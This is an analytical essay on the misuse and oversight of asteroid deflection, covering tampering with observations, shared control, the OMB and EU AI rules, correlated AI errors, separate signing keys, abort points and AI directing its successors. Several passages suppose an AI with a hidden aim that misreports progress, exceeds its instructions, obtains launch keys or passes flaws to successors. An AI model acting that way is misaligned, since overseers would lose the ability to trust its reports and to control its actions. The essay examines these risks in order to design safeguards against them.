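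An attacker could also submit false observations. Ordinary software can already generate positions that fit an invented orbit, so AI adds little to the forgery itself. Other observatories could expose the forgery by looking at the same patch of sky, because their measurements would not match. This protection weakens when an asteroid is very faint. The eight measurements that ruled out a Moon impact by 2024 YR4, for example, all came from one telescope. Someone who altered the data when they all come from one source could mislead every orbit centre at once, because the centres would use the same measurements.

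Tampering would be most dangerous if one AI system both assessed the threat and controlled the deflection. Such a system, which no space agency has, might calculate the orbit, recommend a deflection direction and then steer an ion beam spacecraft for several years. A fault or a hidden aim could affect every stage, and the system's own progress reports might show nothing wrong. METR's investigation of OpenAI agents that exceeded their limits is evidence that agents can act outside their instructions, although those agents did not control spacecraft.

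Controllers can correct an ion beam's push as they go, which makes mistakes easier to fix but would also help someone who seized control aim the asteroid. Ord suggests that nuclear explosions might be the better method to develop because they are too imprecise to direct an asteroid at a chosen country. That imprecision would not deter an attacker willing to hit Earth anywhere, and developing the method would mean preparing nuclear devices for use in space, which has its own dangers.

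### What defenders could gain

AI could reduce the risk of misuse by helping astronomers find asteroids earlier, because a longer warning allows a weaker deflection system. By the formula used in the table, moving an asteroid by one Earth radius requires changing its speed by 6.7 centimetres per second with one year's warning and 3.4 millimetres per second with twenty. An attacker with twenty years to work would get about 25 chances per natural impact from the stronger system and 1.3 from the weaker one. Better telescopes would help in the same way, even without AI.

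Software could also help detect asteroids that someone had moved. Surveys often photograph known objects while looking for new ones, and an asteroid with a changed orbit would gradually drift from its predicted position. Fixed programs can compare observed and predicted positions, while trained classifiers could help recover faint objects from poor images. An attacker would have to avoid notice for months or years, because defenders would need only one reliable detection.

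These gains seem more solid than AI's likely benefits to an attacker, because astronomers already use software to find and track asteroids. The gains do much less to address the danger of an asteroid being shifted towards another country. If a government openly pushed an asteroid towards its neighbour, better tracking would only give the neighbour a clearer warning.

### Safeguards against misuse

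The table gives a rough judgement of how much each safeguard would help.

| Safeguard | Attack | Accident | Shifted danger | Cover for weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay construction | A lot | A lot | Little | A lot |
| Share control | A lot | Some | A lot, if endangered countries have a vote | Some |
| Publish orbits and mission plans | Some | A lot | Some | Some |
| Separate assessment from launch | Some | Some | Some | Little |

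DART has already shown that a kinetic impactor can work, so it is too late to delay deflection technology entirely, but governments can still hold off on building a standing fleet or very strong systems. SMPAG's advice in the 2025 exercise, to design spacecraft early without building them, saves some time in an emergency and leaves no finished spacecraft for an attacker to seize. This compromise works worst for asteroids that astronomers discover late.

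Deudney wants an international consortium of spacefaring states to handle deflection. Open Forum's *Planet wars* would give such a consortium sole legal authority, and compares letting companies move asteroids to letting private firms develop the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s. The comparison exaggerates what a DART-sized mission can do but would fit a company with a much more powerful deflection system. In 1994 Sagan and Ostro considered it "wildly unrealistic" to limit the technology to the United Nations or to spread it among many countries as a counterbalance.

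The voting rule would matter as much as the membership. Suppose five governments share control, and each has a 95% chance of approving a necessary mission and a 5% chance of approving a harmful one. If all five must agree, a harmful mission almost never passes, but a necessary one passes only 77% of the time. If three are enough, a necessary mission passes 99.9% of the time and a harmful one about 0.1%. These figures assume the governments judge independently. If they all relied on the same AI system, tampering with that system could sway all five votes.

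Open data would be easier to agree on. Vision of Earth (2019) proposes that countries share all asteroid trajectories and give the United Nations the details of every mission that touches an asteroid. An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, would check compliance. Publishing orbits would help an attacker find suitable asteroids, but anyone able to launch a deflection mission could probably calculate the orbits anyway.

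Vision of Earth also proposes forbidding anyone to put an asteroid wider than 20 metres on a course that meets Earth. This rule would be clear for mining companies but harder to apply in an emergency, because a deflection that fell short would break it, as would a deliberate partial deflection into the ocean. Brooks (1997) suggested that international bodies might eventually have to decide whether, when and how to test deflection methods, which would bring tests as well as emergencies under common rules.

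Separating the people who assess a threat from those who launch a mission would make it harder to invent or exaggerate an emergency. These roles are only partly separate now, because NASA coordinates the International Asteroid Warning Network, runs one of the three main orbit centres and would fly any American mission. The other two centres check NASA's calculations, but that check would be much weaker if all three used the same AI system.

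## What oversight do one-shot AI decisions need?

An AI system can recommend a bad deflection even if no one has attacked it, so governments would also need safeguards against errors. Existing rules provide few. Among the main laws and commitments on human control of AI, only a memo from the American budget office would clearly apply to a system that recommended a deflection, and even that memo would probably not cover a nuclear mission.

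### The American memo on high-impact AI

The Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025 to govern how federal agencies use AI. It sets extra requirements for "high-impact" uses, in which an AI system's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. Its list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes the movement of craft on land, at sea, in the air or underground. The list does not mention spacecraft, but it is not exhaustive, and a recommendation that could determine which city an asteroid hits plainly affects safety.

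Before a high-impact use begins, the agency has to test the system and assess its likely effects. Someone who did not help develop the system has to review that assessment, and a named official has to sign to accept the risk. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators and keep it under human oversight, or stop using it. The memo's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so Sentry-II and SMART Nav would be exempt, but a general model planning a mission would not.

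These requirements suit software that an agency uses every day. Tests have to reflect "expected real-world outcomes", but nobody has a record of such outcomes for asteroid deflection. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. In an asteroid emergency, officials could make that argument against almost any requirement that took time.

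Agencies can also use the phrase "principal basis" to avoid the high-impact label. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, agencies reported 110 uses that the memo presumes are high-impact but that they had decided were not, often because the AI's output was not the principal basis for a decision. NASA could similarly argue that the President had also listened to engineers. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, thinks it would be easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. A system that recommended deflections would clearly meet that test.

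NASA has rarely needed to apply the memo. It reported 425 uses of AI for 2025, most of them in research. It first identified three as potentially high-impact, then concluded that they were not, and it now has one high-impact use. The memo's rules are still in force. Agencies had to make their high-impact uses comply by April 2026, and FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that the federal personnel office advised agencies in August on which uses are probably not high-impact.

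The memo does not cover AI that is part of a national security system, as Mondaq's *OMB Directs Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption and Devise Governance Strategy* notes. A mission with a nuclear device would probably rely on such systems. Other policies govern these systems, but the public would probably learn much less about how officials had checked the AI.

### Laws and promises elsewhere

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is more specific. The version on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires that overseers be able to understand a high-risk system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output, and bring it to a halt "in a safe state". The article does not apply yet. It takes effect on 2 December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for the other, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

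The EU AI Act does not list asteroid deflection as a high-risk use, and it exempts AI that serves only military, defence or national security purposes. The Act would probably cover a system that decided where to send emergency crews first after an impact. It would not bind NASA's decisions about deflection, and ESA is not an EU body.

The international commitments mostly concern nuclear weapons. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use them, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Donald Trump and Xi went further in November 2026. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US Treasury Secretary says the two agreed that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". *Trump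 and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how this will work. Both are political statements that no court can enforce.

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) calls for human control over the systems that command nuclear weapons, including any that use AI. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, but it does not bind member states. All the nuclear weapons states abstained or voted against it, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026). These are the states most likely to have a nuclear device to send to an asteroid.

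Britain wants nations to agree more broadly that humans must always keep control of AI. Andy Burnham called for this in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, which the UK Prime Minister's Office published on 30 November 2026. Britain plans to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight and independent checks when it chairs the G20 in 2027. Such a compact could cover asteroid deflection, but it is only a proposal so far.

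All these texts require a person to be in control, but they say little about what that person needs to prevent a mistake when there is only one attempt. Several measures could help, but each has drawbacks.

### Criteria agreed before the emergency

Governments could settle the weights and thresholds for a deflection before anyone knows where the next risk corridor lies. This would make it harder for a government to back whichever rule protected its own people. The negotiation might take years, but it would use none of the warning time and could save months of argument in an emergency.

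Agreed criteria can still be wrong for a particular case. SMPAG had good reason not to apply its own threshold to 2024 YR4, but an AI system that followed it literally would have started planning a mission. The agreement would therefore have to specify who may depart from the criteria and what reasons they must give.

Governments could also test draft criteria on past exercises. If the weights favoured pushing the fictional asteroid 2024 PDC25 south, towards Cape Town, and South Africa rejected the result, governments would learn that their agreement was weaker than it looked. It would be much better to learn this before a real asteroid is on its way.

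### Reversible steps first

Governments could also start with the steps they can undo or learn from. They would pay for designs before spacecraft, measure the asteroid before pushing it, and try a small push before a large one. This limits the damage from a wrong assumption, because they can discover it before they have used all their resources.

Suppose a deflection requires a speed change of 10 millimetres per second, and each impactor delivers 2 if debris adds no push. Cautious planners would send five. If the first one delivers 4 because debris doubles the push, and later strikes behave the same way, only two more are needed.

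Waiting to measure the first result weakens later pushes because they have less time to work. If the impact is ten years away, waiting a year reduces the effect of the remaining pushes by 10%, and two more impactors are still enough in this example. If the impact is two years away, waiting a year halves their effect, and planners would need three more impactors.

Even a small first push is irreversible. It could move the impact point into another country, and the second set of spacecraft, meant to complete the deflection, might then fail or lose its funding. Governments should therefore have the second set ready before the first one strikes.

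### Independent systems that must agree

Governments could require two AI systems to reach the same recommendation separately. This would catch errors that only one system makes, but two systems trained in similar ways will share many errors, especially if they were trained on the same simulator or one was trained on the other's answers.

Suppose governments have settled the criteria, so that either north or south is the right answer, and each system is wrong in 10% of cases. If p is that error rate and ρ is the correlation between the two systems' errors, the chance that both are wrong is

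p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

A correlation of 0 means that one system's errors don't help predict the other's, and a correlation of 1 means that they always fail together.

| Correlation (ρ) | Systems disagree | Both are wrong | Chance that an agreed answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% of cases | 1% of cases | 1.2% |
| 0.25 | 13.5% | 3.3% | 3.8% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 5.5% | 6.0% |
| 1 | Never | 10% | 10% |

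The more alike two AI systems are, the more often they agree and the less their agreement shows that they are right. Officials who see two systems agree on every exercise should suspect that the systems are nearly identical, even though the agreement might seem reassuring. Testers should count the mistakes the systems share on problems with known answers, such as orbits and launch dates, rather than how often they agree.

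Systems that work in different ways should share fewer errors. A general model, conventional mission-planning software and a team of engineers could each work on the problem without access to the others' answers until all had finished. Observations from a different telescope would help more than a third model analyzing the same data.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is a precedent for this kind of double check. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces in a crowd, before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. Even two careful people can make the same mistake if they both rely on the same blurred photograph.

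Preparing a second plan might take months, but 14 years of warning would leave time for that. Settling disagreements could take longer. In the example, fully independent systems disagree in almost one case in five. If a disagreement blocked the launch, the asteroid could hit because of the requirement, so governments would need to set a date after which named people choose between the two plans.

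### Separate powers to recommend and to launch

Under this arrangement, the AI system that plans a mission cannot command the spacecraft. It hands its plan to people, who approve it and sign the commands with a cryptographic key that the system does not hold. The spacecraft rejects any command without that signature. A planning system with a fault or a hidden aim could still give bad advice, but it could not act on it itself.

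Signing a launch order takes hours or days, a negligible delay for a mission that takes years. An ion beam needs more frequent commands, but people could approve limits on the direction and strength of its push in advance and let simple onboard software make small corrections within those limits.

The separation could fail technically if an AI agent obtained the key, or if someone broke the signature scheme during a flight lasting years. It could also fail in practice if the people with the key got all their information from the planning system, because they would then sign whatever it recommended. They would need their own advisers with access to the original observations.

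### Abort points

An abort point is a planned moment when people can still cancel or change a step. It lets them act on new information, such as a better estimate of the asteroid's mass. Reviews during a spacecraft's flight don't use up warning time, because the spacecraft is travelling anyway.

After the last abort point, a halt order is useless. With DART's weak thrusters (a ≈ 0.001 m/s²), moving its path sideways by a distance d took a time of

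t = √(2d / a).

If DART was heading for the centre of Dimorphos, it had to move about 75 metres to miss. That would have taken about six and a half minutes of continuous thrust, and a command from Earth needed another 37 seconds to reach the spacecraft, 11 million kilometres away. An order sent less than about seven minutes before impact could not have prevented the collision.

People also need time to notice a problem and decide what to do, so the last useful moment to raise an alarm comes earlier still. For an asteroid 300 million kilometres from Earth, the pictures that revealed the problem would take 17 minutes to reach Earth, and a command would take another 17 minutes to travel back.

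Stopping the software also doesn't stop the spacecraft. With its engines off, DART would have kept coasting at 6 kilometres per second. If controllers had switched off SMART Nav an hour before impact, when it was still steering towards Didymos, the spacecraft might have hit the wrong asteroid.

A slow push can also be unsafe to stop. Stopping an ion beam halfway could leave the asteroid on course for a country that was safe before the push began, so the safe state that Article 14 requires may not exist. An abort plan therefore has to specify what happens next, such as which course would take the spacecraft past the asteroid, or which other craft would continue the push.

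Abort points also fail if nobody dares to use them. After ten years of work and a billion dollars, officials might find reasons to continue despite a serious warning. They could guard against this by writing down before launch which measurements would make them call off the strike.

### Published reasoning

Governments could publish the observations, assumptions, criteria and rejected options while the plan could still be changed. Outside experts could then look for errors, and endangered countries could check whether the decision followed the criteria. A review lasting a month or two would take up little of a 14-year warning period.

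The model's explanation is the least useful part, because it may leave out what actually drove the recommendation. Publishing the data and programs that others need to repeat the calculation would be more useful. If an outside team started from the same observations and got a different mass or impact point, the discrepancy would be worth investigating, however persuasive the model's explanation was.

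Publication works worst for nuclear missions, because governments would keep details of the devices secret. It can also cause confusion, as the redrawn maps of the 2024 YR4 corridor did. And if experts find an error after the last launch date, they will be able to explain the failure but not prevent it.

### Emergency authority that expires

In an emergency, governments might give an AI system or a small group of officials unusual powers, such as adjusting a push without asking every country in the risk corridor. Those powers could end on a fixed date unless governments voted to renew them. This would keep them from becoming permanent by default and would force a new decision when a developer replaced the model. OMB's memo applies the same idea on a small scale by requiring an agency's chief AI officer to recertify each waiver every year.

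A deflection can last much longer than most emergency powers. In the 2025 exercise, the asteroid was due to arrive thirteen years after the choice. If governments had to renew the authority twelve times in that period and each vote had a 95% chance of passing, the chance that all twelve passed would be 54%. A failed vote could leave the asteroid partly deflected, with nobody authorised to finish the job.

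Governments could reduce this risk by linking the expiry of the AI's authority to events instead of dates. The authority might end when tracking shows that the asteroid will miss Earth, or when people replace the AI system. If it ended early, another organization would have to take over pushing the asteroid immediately. Frequent renewal votes could also become a formality that takes time and provides no oversight.

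### Other decisions that allow only one attempt

Four other decisions are hard or impossible to undo. The first is whether a government warned of a nuclear attack should launch its own missiles. The second is whether to use solar geoengineering, which would cool Earth by reflecting sunlight, for example with particles in the upper atmosphere. The third is whether to release a self-spreading gene drive, a genetic change that can take over a wild population because animals pass it on to more than the usual half of their offspring. The fourth is whether an AI developer should let an AI system direct the design, training and testing of its successors.

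The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Decision | Warning time | Adversary | Quality of models | Partial trials | Safe default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid deflection | Often years | None, though governments' interests conflict | Good for orbits, poor for the effect of an impact | Yes, on harmless asteroids | None, if the asteroid is going to hit |
| Nuclear launch | Minutes | An enemy state | Good for missiles, poor for the enemy's intentions | Exercises only | Usually not launching |
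| Solar geoengineering | Years | None, though governments' interests conflict | Fair for average temperature, poor for regional rainfall | Yes, but small ones reveal little about the climate | Not starting, though warming continues |
| Gene drive release | Years | None, though the species can evolve resistance | Good in cages, poor in the wild | Yes, in cages or with versions that die out | Not releasing, though any disease continues |
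| AI directing its successors | Unknown | Rival developers, and possibly the AI system | Poor | Yes, one generation at a time | Keeping the present system, though rivals may continue |

The last column matters most. With an asteroid on course to hit, requiring too many approvals can be deadly. In the other four cases, people can usually refuse and reconsider later. Delay can still do harm, as malaria would keep killing people while a government debated a gene drive against mosquitoes. But the government could still release the drive next year, whereas it could not recall one it had already released, so it makes sense to require several independent approvals for a gene drive and to treat disagreement as a no. Rules modeled on the asteroid case would make it too easy to go ahead with the other decisions.

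A gene drive also has an unusually early last abort point. In a simple model with random mating and no harm to the carriers, the drive's share of the gene pool grows from p to

p + c × p × (1 − p)

in each generation, where c is the fraction of normal gene copies that the drive converts in animals carrying one of each. If c is 90%, the share rises from 1% to 99% in ten generations, which for mosquitoes can take less than a year. Resistance could slow it down, and scientists could try to release a second drive to counter the first, but that would be another irreversible experiment. After release, a stop button on the AI system that recommended it would do nothing.

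Most of these measures do not fit a nuclear launch. There is no time for a second team or a public review, and publishing the exact criteria could help an enemy avoid triggering them. Separating powers still makes sense, and so does using independent sensors, such as the ground radar that gave Petrov a reason to doubt the 1983 missile alarm.

Solar geoengineering is the closest match to an ion beam. Operators could start with a small amount of reflective particles, measure the effect and adjust, because the particles fall out of the upper atmosphere within a year or two. Expiring authority would be a problem here too. If a programme had masked a lot of warming for decades and then stopped suddenly, that warming would return within years, much faster than it would have arrived without the programme. When the authority expired, operators would therefore have to phase the programme out gradually.

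Checks are especially hard to keep independent when AI directs the building of its successors. The older system might choose the newer one's training data, write its tests and grade the answers, so a mistake or hidden aim could pass from one generation to the next without any check catching it. Developers would need tests that the older system had no part in designing. They could also let only humans start each training run and make the older system's authority expire with every generation.

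Engineers can use the date of the strike, the distance and the strength of the thrusters to calculate the last moment at which an impactor spacecraft can still turn aside. There is no comparable way to work out the last generation at which people could still correct an AI system that builds its own successors. Burnham warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction, but no measurement gives a date for that. Developers would therefore have to treat each new generation as their last chance to stop, and build the next one only if they had good evidence that they could still stop it.
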